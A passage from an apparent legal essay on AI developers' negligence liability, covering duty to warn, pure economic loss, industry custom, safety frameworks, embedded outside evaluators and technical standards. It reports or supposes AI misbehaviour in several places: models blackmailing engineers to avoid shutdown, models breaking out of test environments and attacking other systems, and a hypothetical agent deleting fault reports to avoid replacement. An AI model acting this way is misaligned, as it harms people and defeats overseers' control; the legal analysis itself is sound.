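OpenAI has a strong position on the duty to warn if courts read *Tarasoff* narrowly, because ChatGPT's users are not OpenAI's patients and the reported facts do not include a named target. The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI's staff had singled out the account and read it, and the company had judged it dangerous enough to close. That places the case within even the limited duty that Lior proposes, and OpenAI would not have had to monitor anyone it was not already monitoring.

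The refusals are evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards often worked, though they don't show what it said when it did not refuse. But they also show how often the requests gave OpenAI reason for alarm. OpenAI had closed the first account in June, so the autumn exchanges it relies on must have taken place on a later one. The plaintiffs can ask why so many alarming requests did not lead anyone to investigate that account and discover whose it was.

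Even if the plaintiffs establish a duty and a breach, they will have to prove that a call to the police in June would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. *Tarasoff* shows how hard this could be, because the therapists there did alert the police, who let Poddar go.

Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards. In an April blog post, it said it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That wording is broader than the earlier threshold because it omits "serious physical", but it still requires imminence, the condition that a threat made eight months before an attack is least likely to meet. The plaintiffs cannot use a stricter policy to prove negligence. Federal rules of evidence bar using safety improvements made after an injury for that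 purpose, so that defendants are not discouraged from making them.

### Lost money and emotional harm

In the remaining imagined case, a user tells a model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who pose the case, think it plausible that the developer would be liable if it had failed to take reasonable precautions against such behaviour. But the victims have lost only money, and negligence law does not usually protect people from what lawyers call pure economic loss.

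In the leading case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (New York, 1931), a lender lost money after relying on accountants' careless audit of a company. The accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence, because they had no contract or other special relationship with it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Plaintiffs can likewise usually recover for emotional harm only in a few situations, such as when they were in physical danger or watched a close relative die. In one New Jersey case that Ramakrishnan cites, a restaurant that served meat to vegetarians owed them no duty to avoid the distress it caused.

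Ramakrishnan argues that these rules will leave some victims of AI models without a remedy. A sales agent built on a carelessly tested model might defraud a customer. A chatbot might hold sexual conversations with a child and cause severe distress but no physical injury. A shop's security system might lock an innocent customer inside. If a human did these things deliberately, the victim could sue for an intentional tort, such as fraud or false imprisonment. But the victim cannot sue a model, and its developer did not intend the harm, so under the traditional rules the developer may owe nothing, however careless it was.

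His solution is a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release models that behave in ways that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did the same. A developer would be liable only if it failed to take that care. He separately proposes making carelessness easier to prove when a model clearly malfunctions. The new duty is narrower than a general duty to avoid causing economic or emotional harm, which he rejects. That general duty could make OpenAI liable to users who were deeply attached to GPT-4o and grieved when the company withdrew it. A general duty to avoid helping others commit fraud could expose a programming teacher to a suit whenever a pupil committed fraud.

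Ramakrishnan supports the proposal partly by analogy with employers. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely economic. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he was at special risk of committing fraud. Ramakrishnan points out that developers have seen models deceive people in tests, and that they made the models, whereas the bank only hired the employee. He adds that courts have created new torts before when the law lagged behind common moral opinion, as they did for invasion of privacy. Courts are also more willing, he argues, to protect people from economic loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care.

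His argument from developers' voluntary safety commitments is weaker. He thinks courts could use these commitments to governments to prevent developers from denying responsibility for their models' misconduct. He concedes that a victim would struggle to show she had relied on the commitments, but answers that governments relied on them on the public's behalf. In the 2023 White House commitments he cites, however, developers promised to test for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. Reading those promises as accepting responsibility whenever a sales agent cheats a customer is a considerable stretch.

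The proposal would also be difficult to apply. Fraud requires a person to know that a statement is false or to be reckless about its truth. A model that invents a refund policy may produce the same words whether it is pursuing a sale or making an error, so a court would need some way to tell deceit from error. Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability applies more strongly to a model used by millions of people. Ramakrishnan responds by starting with victims who reasonably believed the model's statements, and he leaves open whether the duty should also protect people who trusted the model unreasonably. He acknowledges that a duty to prevent models from disclosing private information could be expensive for developers, but thinks the case for it is equally compelling.

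Developers can also object that if a chatbot's answers count as protected speech under the US First Amendment, a broad duty of care over their content might be unconstitutional. Fear of liability might also lead developers to block lawful discussion of suicide, weapons or medicine. Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for careless content. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals.

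A duty modelled on fraud or threats is easier to defend than a general duty to give careful answers, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud or true threats when humans commit them. It is less clear how the First Amendment would apply to a chatbot that encourages a depressed adult to die. In *Garcia*, the judge said that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and the settlement prevented an appeal court from reviewing that view. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow in the Florida State University case has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

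## Industry practice as evidence of reasonable care

If a court accepts that a developer owed the victim a duty of care, the jury has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Few jurors know how much testing an AI model needs, so lawyers on both sides tell them what comparable companies do. An industry's ordinary practice, called custom, is often the most concrete evidence of reasonable care the jury hears. But custom doesn't settle the question, and the classic explanation of why comes from a case about two tugboats.

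### *The T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. An easterly gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and two barges sank. According to Judge Learned Hand's opinion, the owners of the coal sued the barge company, which sued the tugs.

Government forecasters at Arlington, Virginia, broadcast a weather report twice a day. On March 8 they predicted rising winds from the east and southeast, and four other tugs took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the forecast. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* kept going. The tugs' owner had not supplied radio receivers. The captains had brought their own, which Hand called "partly a toy, partly a part of the equipment", but these did not work.

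In the trial decision, *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the owner argued that the weather had looked fair until the tugs were far beyond the breakwater. When the storm broke, turning back would have been extremely dangerous and achieved nothing. The judge still found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radios. One captain had testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried them, and the judge thought the practice almost universal.

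On appeal in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, read the evidence differently. Many of those radios belonged to the captains, and only one towing company supplied its tugs with sets. The defendant had done what nearly all its competitors did, but Hand held it liable anyway. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must make the final decision about what care is required, he reasoned, because there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their ...".

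Hand did not need to go that far. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so the tug owner had no settled custom to rely on. Hand said a court can then conclude that the firms that thought the device necessary were right and the others were too slack. The facts also favoured the barge company. A receiver cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and protected against the danger that sank the barges. The *Montrose*'s captain admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had received such a forecast.

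### Following custom and departing from it

Custom therefore helps plaintiffs more than defendants. A company's failure to take a customary safety precaution is strong evidence of breach, because its competitors have shown that the precaution is practical and affordable. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (New York, 1982), a tenant was badly hurt when the glass door of his bathtub enclosure shattered. Landlords had been fitting shatterproof glass for years, and New York's highest court held that a jury could find the landlord negligent largely on that basis. But it added that jurors must still decide whether it was reasonable to expect the landlord to follow the custom.

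Following industry custom gives a company evidence of reasonable care. That evidence is often persuasive, since jurors may hesitate to condemn an entire industry. The company can still lose in court if the industry has neglected a cheap precaution against a serious danger.

The custom also has to concern the danger that hurt the plaintiff. For example, if every developer filtered its chatbot's answers to avoid embarrassing headlines, that would be little evidence of how well a reasonable developer protects power grids from hackers.

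### The rule for doctors and lawyers

Malpractice law gives custom a larger role. Choi explains that courts generally hold doctors and lawyers liable only for departing from an established practice of their profession. A doctor may follow a minority school of thought even if most other doctors vehemently disagree with it. A patient usually needs an expert witness from the doctor's field to show that the doctor fell short, and jurors cannot decide for themselves that the whole profession should have done better. Some American states have moved closer to an ordinary reasonable care standard, but the traditional rule remains influential.

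The best-known English version comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or physical restraints, and the convulsions broke his pelvis. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent, and the jury found for the hospital.

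*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this deference. A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered severe brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his windpipe, had one attended. The House of Lords held that a judge can, in rare cases, reject a body of professional opinion that has no logical basis. It found the defence experts' opinion logical, so the claim failed.

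The leading American exception is *Helling v. Carey* (Washington, 1974). Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors did not test for until she was 32. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's highest court held the doctors negligent anyway, since the test was simple, cheap and harmless. In 1998, Vermont's highest court cited both *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* in a malpractice case against a lawyer.

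*Helling* also shows why courts usually defer to professionals. At a hypothetical $5 per test, doctors would spend $125,000 to find one case among 25,000 young patients, not counting the cost of false alarms. That might be worth paying to save someone's sight, but the choice is far less obvious than it seems to a court considering one blind patient and one cheap test. The year after the decision, Washington's legislature passed a statute intended to restore the professional standard.

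### Whether AI developers are professionals

Choi leans towards the professional standard partly because AI methods are changing fast. He adds that developers and their applications differ so much that a court would struggle to find one standard for them all. Conventional software is a discouraging precedent, because after long efforts to define "reasonable" development the field remains sharply divided, with little evidence that any one approach is safer than another.

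Choi denies that a customary standard would amount to self-regulation. AI experts would have to testify in court about what their industry does, which would make its practices more transparent. Developers would also remain liable for practices that are obviously unacceptable. He wants someone to compile a list of such practices for AI, much as the Federal Trade Commission (a US consumer protection agency) and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity.

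His argument is most persuasive for technical choices on which competent engineers disagree, such as which of two training methods makes a model less likely to deceive its users. A jury has no good way to settle that dispute. The argument is less persuasive for decisions about whether to test a model at all, or to release it after a bad result. These decisions depend on how much risk a company may impose on other people, and expertise in machine learning gives its staff no special authority on that question.

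Choi himself gives a reason to doubt that frontier developers need the professional rule. He observes that commercial AI companies use fairly similar methods and that few people have the skills and money to compete with them, so the companies may well reach a consensus. A few companies that train neural networks in much the same way don't closely resemble rival schools of medicine. A customary standard would also be easy to abuse with so few companies, because one with unusually lax practices could call itself a minority school. However, *Bolam* requires a responsible body of opinion, and a judge could decide that one company with a commercial interest in the answer does not qualify.

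Developers also have a different relationship with the people they put at risk. Patients choose their doctors, and doctors have licensing boards and a professional duty to put their patients first. The owner of a machine wrecked by a computer worm usually hasn't chosen the developer, whose first loyalty is to its own business. American courts have generally declined to treat even ordinary programmers as professionals in this sense. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to create a tort of "computer malpractice".

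Professional status would bring developers risks as well as benefits. Choi notes that the usual bar on recovering pure economic loss does not apply to malpractice claims, so a customer who lost only money might be able to sue. For now, courts are more likely to hold a frontier developer to ordinary reasonable care and treat its rivals' practices as important evidence.

### What frontier developers do

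Much of the public evidence about industry practice comes from safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find any. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 published frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

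Most of the frameworks follow a similar sequence. The developer defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. It then tests whether its models are approaching that threshold. If one is, the developer adds safeguards against misuse and strengthens security against theft of the model's weights. If these protections are not good enough, it stops deployment or even development.

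The table shows how many of the 12 frameworks contain each element, and how many of those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI do.

| Element | All 12 developers | The five |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | 5 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | 5 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 5 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 5 |
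| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | 4 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 4 |
| Tests meant to reveal a model's full capabilities | 7 | 4 |

The choice of comparison group therefore matters. A plaintiff suing one of the five companies can say that all of its close competitors have capability thresholds, while three in four of the full dozen do. In each row where the five are not unanimous, xAI is the exception. A company might take a precaution that its framework omits, but it would need other evidence to show this.

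The frameworks agree most about the dangers to look for. Eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Only half cover the use of AI to speed up AI research, which some developers fear could make models more powerful faster than anyone can control them. A frontier developer would struggle to defend releasing a major model without testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or hack into computers.

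Setting danger thresholds is close to customary among AI companies, but there is much less agreement about where to set them, and no particular threshold is customary. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers a model that gives novices with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level includes similar help for someone of medium skill, such as a person with a science education, and its "Critical" level is reserved for models that make this significantly easier for people with little skill. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. The same model might therefore trigger the strictest safeguards at one company and weaker ones, or none, at another.

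Published policies are also imperfect evidence of what companies do. Hand counted radios that tugs actually carried, whereas a safety framework records an intention, sometimes a weak one. xAI's covers thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The documents change quickly, too. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but according to Signal and Syntax (2026), a news site, Anthropic had reached version 3 by April 2026. A plaintiff would therefore want testimony and internal records showing whether developers had run the tests and put the safeguards in place.

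Because the industry is small, custom is easier to prove but less reassuring. A practice can become universal if five or six companies adopt it, and each company can easily learn what the others do. They can also all settle for the same inadequate precaution. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. These meetings could produce an unusually clear custom. But the companies setting it would gain the most from a lenient one, which is a good reason to keep Hand's rule that an industry cannot set its own test.

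### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies may be the industry's nearest equivalent to a new safety device. Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The danger also depends on company procedures that an outsider cannot examine by testing the model, such as whether monitoring software covers every internal use.

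There was already some precedent for giving outside evaluators internal access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and that Anthropic decides what falls within those categories.

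METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted this evidence, so readers know that independent experts saw it, but they cannot check most of it themselves.

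OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

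OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls well short of this. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

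### Removing hacking material from training data

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, took a different kind of precaution in October 2026. It planned to publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would then lose control of it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company first reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

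Like the tugs' radios, the precaution was available and one company had adopted it, but its benefit was much smaller. The filtered model still solved most of the test's problems and was far more capable than its predecessor, presumably because general skill at programming and reasoning also helps a model hack. Filtering may also have made the model less useful to defenders of computer systems, who need to understand attacks.

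### Suing a developer that did neither

In a hypothetical 2027 case, a developer has no outside evaluators and has left hacking material in its training data. During testing, one of its unreleased models escapes onto the internet and destroys a hospital's records. The hospital argues that outside evaluators would have noticed that the model was dangerous or that its containment was poor. It cites Anthropic and OpenAI, just as Hand cited the one towing company that supplied radios. If the developer signed the White House accord, the hospital can add that the developer agreed that an independent auditor or evaluator should check its controls.

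The developer replies that two recent pilots do not establish a custom. Their terms differ, and OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. The developer also says that its internal safety team did the same work without the risk of leaking secrets to competitors. A smaller developer might add that few organisations are qualified to do the job and that the largest companies have already hired them.

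These are respectable arguments about custom, but under *The T.J. Hooper* the hospital can win without proving a custom if it shows that evaluators were a sensible precaution at a modest cost. Half a dozen salaries are trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model, although lost secrets and delays may not be. Causation would be harder to prove. OpenAI gave METR access in early 2026, and one of its models still broke out of a test environment that July. The hospital could answer that METR's exercise was brief and that evaluators with continuous access would have done better, but it would need evidence that they would probably have found this fault and that the developer would have acted on it. A court could not simply assume that the developer would have acted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's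 leaders disregarded safety concerns raised inside the company, and that its models started breaking into other organisations' systems some months later.

Suppose instead that the developer publishes its model's weights and criminals use the model to attack the hospital. Evaluators looking for deceptive models might not have prevented the attack, so the hospital would do better to cite Moonshot. It can argue that a developer with no way to monitor users or withdraw the model had particular reason to remove dangerous knowledge before publishing the weights. It can add that if a Chinese start-up could afford to do so, a richer American company could too.

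The developer can use Moonshot's own figures in its defence. A fall from 90.5% to 81% means that filtering stopped the model from solving roughly one in ten of the problems it could otherwise have solved. If real attacks resemble the test, the criminals would probably have succeeded anyway, so the hospital would not have shown that the failure to filter caused its loss. It would need to prove that this attack depended on knowledge that filtering would have removed, or that more thorough filtering would have worked much better. The developer of a closed model can also argue that filtering may add less protection than it would for an open model, because the developer can block requests and close accounts.

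Timing matters in both cases because jurors must judge a developer by what was reasonable when it acted. A plaintiff injured in early 2026 could not fault a company for ignoring examples from that autumn. The *Hooper*'s owner lost partly because radio was already familiar in 1928. A plaintiff with an early claim would likewise need to show that the idea behind the precaution was already well known, even if nobody had fully adopted the precaution.

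### A developer's own rules and reports

A plaintiff may be able to rely on a developer's own documents instead of evidence about other companies. Courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a company's own statements against it, and developers publish system cards that report the tests they ran on a model and the safeguards they added. A system card that reports dangerous hacking skills helps prove that the developer could foresee an attack. A safety framework that lists a precaution makes it difficult to argue that the precaution was unknown or impractical. Documents written for investors can also matter. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is too general to prove that Anthropic foresaw a particular accident, but it would make a claim of complete surprise harder to believe.

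Departures from a company's own policy can be more damaging. In its framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If it released such a model with a safeguard that its engineers had called inadequate, the plaintiff's lawyer would read the commitment to the jury and then call the engineers to testify. OpenAI might have a good explanation, such as a different safeguard that worked equally well. Without one, jurors may well conclude that the company knew what precautions reasonable care required and chose not to take them.

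Most American courts do not let a company's internal rules alone set the standard of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (Indiana, 2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section sued, citing the company's safety manuals. The trial judge told the jury that the manuals tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary. Indiana's highest court held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial, because the test is objective and a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires.

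The rule also keeps developers willing to write strict policies. If breaking an internal rule automatically proved negligence, a developer that promised ten tests and ran nine would be worse off than one that promised two and ran two, even though it had been more careful. Lawyers would then advise their clients to promise as little as possible. The same principle stops a company from lowering the standard by writing a weak policy. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, for example, OpenAI says it did not contact the police because the shooter's account did not meet its threshold for doing so, but a jury could still find that threshold too high.

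Even with this protection, candid records carry some legal risk. An embedded evaluator's warning could become a plaintiff's strongest evidence if the developer ignored it, and a court can order a developer to hand over passages it redacted from the public version. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer vague policies and fewer outside reports. But a frontier developer that published no framework would have to explain to a jury why all its main competitors had published one and it had not.

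## Research and technical standards as evidence of reasonable care

Research papers and technical standards can show a jury what a careful developer could have known and done before any competitor did it, whereas industry practice shows only what developers already do.

Suppose a chemical plant schedules its maintenance with an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. In September 2026 the agent reads an email saying that the plant will soon replace it. The agent deletes reports of a faulty valve that would have made its work look bad, and the valve bursts and burns a worker. She sues the agent's developer for negligence.

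Her lawyer has to show that the developer could have foreseen something like this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study Anthropic published in 2025, in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Although the engineers and companies were fictional, the study is good evidence that a developer should have expected some agents to misbehave when threatened with replacement. It does not show how often they do so in real workplaces.

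The worker also has to identify a feasible precaution. She needs experiments in which a training method or a monitoring tool reduced the misbehaviour at a bearable cost. Research on the danger alone is not enough for this, because people can know about a danger for years before anyone finds a remedy. Without a remedy, she could still argue that nobody should have sold the agent to chemical plants. She also has to prove what was known when the developer acted, which may be long before the trial.

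### The bar on hindsight

Almost any accident looks foreseeable once it has happened, so courts try to disregard what people learned later. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an English hospital had stored glass ampoules of a spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant. The phenol seeped in through cracks too fine to see, and injections given in 1947 paralysed two patients. The danger did not become generally known until 1951. Lord Justice Denning said that the court must not look at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the Court of Appeal found that the hospital had not been negligent.

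American courts apply the same principle to technical standards. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, contrast two decisions. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (Mississippi, 2002), the court held that a 1975 engineering standard could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiff rely on a standard newer than the machine that caused the injury, because he used it only to show that a more stable design had been feasible. A paper published in December 2026 therefore could not show what the agent's developer should have known in September, but it might help an expert explain that the developer could have built a safer agent with the technology available in September.

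The rule against using a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence has a similar exception. If the developer tells the jury that a precaution was impossible, the worker can show that the developer adopted it a month after the accident.

Publication dates matter less when the defendant did the research, because an internal experiment counts against the defendant from the day its staff see the result. With a closed model, the relevant conduct may also continue after release, so the worker can argue that the developer should have responded to research published while the agent was already in use. The developer of an open model has its last real chance to act on the day of release. Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes about timing to become routine because developers update AI systems so often.

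### Expert witnesses and the judge

A lawyer usually cannot hand the jury a research paper, because nobody can cross-examine a document. An expert witness has to explain the research and apply it to the case. In federal courts, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury and rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably.

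In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the method behind an expert's testimony themselves. They can ask whether anyone has tested it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this scrutiny to engineers and other technical experts. Peer review is only one factor, so judges can admit testimony that relies on unreviewed work. This matters for AI because researchers publish much of their work on company websites. Many state courts use a similar test, while others ask mainly whether the field generally accepts the method.

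Experts often fail this test because they never connect their sources to the facts. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp.* (2001), the judge excluded an expert who listed the applicable standards in his report but did not apply them. An expert who cites no standard can sometimes still testify, but the other side can use the omission to attack the expert's credibility. Where no standard fits exactly, some courts let the expert argue from an equivalent one. Hurwitz and Lu expect many such arguments about AI.

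The worker's expert would therefore have to explain why experiments on an Anthropic model are relevant to another company's agent. The most convincing method would be to retrain a copy of the defendant's model with the proposed remedy and test whether it still hid faults. That would require a court order for access to the model and a lot of computing power. The defendant could run the same experiment far more easily, and its lawyers would have to consider how a jury might view its failure to do so.

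A judge may exclude even reliable evidence if the danger that it will confuse or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value. Hurwitz and Lu compare technical standards with early X-rays, which doctors in the 1890s feared would awe jurors who did not understand their limitations. Courts began admitting the images in 1897, with experts to interpret them. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves in court. Developers may start running certain safety tests for the same reason.

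### What courts have done with technical standards

Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for reported decisions, using queries such as "industry standard" near "liability". They read the results and kept the 107 cases that discussed industry standards in a relevant way. Most of the ones they describe concern physical equipment, such as ladders, forklifts and cars. The sample is too small for statistical analysis and leaves out unreported cases, so they describe patterns instead of estimating how often each side wins.

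They also disclose that they gave ChatGPT their case summaries and outlines, and asked it to find further patterns and write a first draft of the survey and of the discussion of AI. Hurwitz then revised the draft. They prompted ChatGPT to look for invented citations, but at least one faulty citation survived. A footnote refers to "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which joins the names of two separate cases that the article cites elsewhere. Anyone relying on a particular case from the survey should look it up first.

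Hurwitz and Lu sort the cases by what a party wanted the standard to prove.

| What the standard is offered to prove | An example from the survey |
|---|---|
| Duty | In *Syngenta* (2017), a court rejected the argument that a company owed a duty because it had undertaken to follow an industry policy. |
| Breach, or a defect in a product | In *Bhoodai* (2022), jurors could treat international standards as one factor in judging due care. |
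| Feasibility | In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), industry custom could help show whether a safer design was practical and what it would cost. |
| Knowledge | In *Crawford* (2020), investigators' reports on earlier accidents were relevant to whether the danger was foreseeable. |
| Causation, or the victim's own fault | In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, a court excluded a hammer standard because jurors might have thought it legally bound the user. |
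| Misrepresentation | In *Herrera* (2023), an expert could testify that the defendant had advertised compliance with a standard without testing for it. |
| Damages | In *Hernandez* (2015), a forklift's compliance with standards helped defeat a claim for punitive damages. |

Across these uses, compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. Support for this finding extends beyond the sample to the Restatement and Hand's rule that an industry cannot set its own test. The main exceptions come from statutes. Michigan, for instance, has protected the makers of federally approved drugs from most liability. Pennsylvania, by contrast, bars manufacturers from using compliance as evidence in some product cases, because its courts want jurors to judge the product rather than the company's conduct.

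A favourable standard may do little to protect a defendant. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), the judge allowed Tesla to use an industry classification of driving automation to argue that its system required constant supervision by the driver, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

Hurwitz and Lu predict that AI standards will enter lawsuits mainly as support for expert testimony, and that courts are unlikely to treat them as defining the duty or shielding those who comply, at least in the near term. Older standards for railways and cars drew on decades of accidents, but committees are writing AI standards before most of the accidents have happened, so these standards reflect much less experience that a court could defer to. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) go further, saying that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force"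 through tort law. They are right that a plaintiff can cite a voluntary standard, but the tugboat case they rely on supports the authority of written standards less well than it supports a court's power to require more than the industry already does.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The two best-known AI standards describe how companies should organise their work on risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. Its four parts cover assigning responsibility for risks (govern), working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong (map), testing for those problems (measure), and deciding what to do about them (manage). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, sets requirements for a similar management system, and an outside auditor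 can certify that a company meets them.

Neither standard sets a maximum acceptable rate of failure. Two developers could both identify the risk of an agent hiding faults, put someone in charge of it, test for it and record their decision to launch. One might launch after its agent hides faults in one test out of ten, the other after one in ten thousand. Both could have a well-documented process and the same certificate, although the first agent is a thousand times more likely to hide a fault. As Choi notes, the NIST framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks reliably.

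Compliance therefore gives a jury little evidence of whether a particular safeguard was good enough. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a chatbot company that had a proper governance process but never considered what its product should do when a young user talks about self-harm. The process would be one point in the company's favour, but it would not rebut the complaint.

Like a system card, the paperwork may be more useful for proving what the company knew. If the agent's developer had listed "conceals faults when threatened with replacement" as a risk in June, it would struggle to argue that the September accident was unforeseeable. A developer that had kept no records and run no tests, however, could not show that it had any safety process.

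Kierans and colleagues want NIST to make the framework more informative by having companies document how and why they traded off risks against other goals. They draw on research into the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Such records would give a court better evidence of the reasoning it has to judge.

The parties will also argue about who a standard is meant for. Some courts have refused to let plaintiffs use workplace safety rules against manufacturers, because those rules bind employers. The agent's developer could similarly say that monitoring the agent was the plant's job, and that the worker's expert is citing guidance written for companies that use AI.

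### When omitting a published method becomes negligent

Research on alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, is more specific than either standard. Kutasov and colleagues tested remedies for much the same failure as at the chemical plant. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time.

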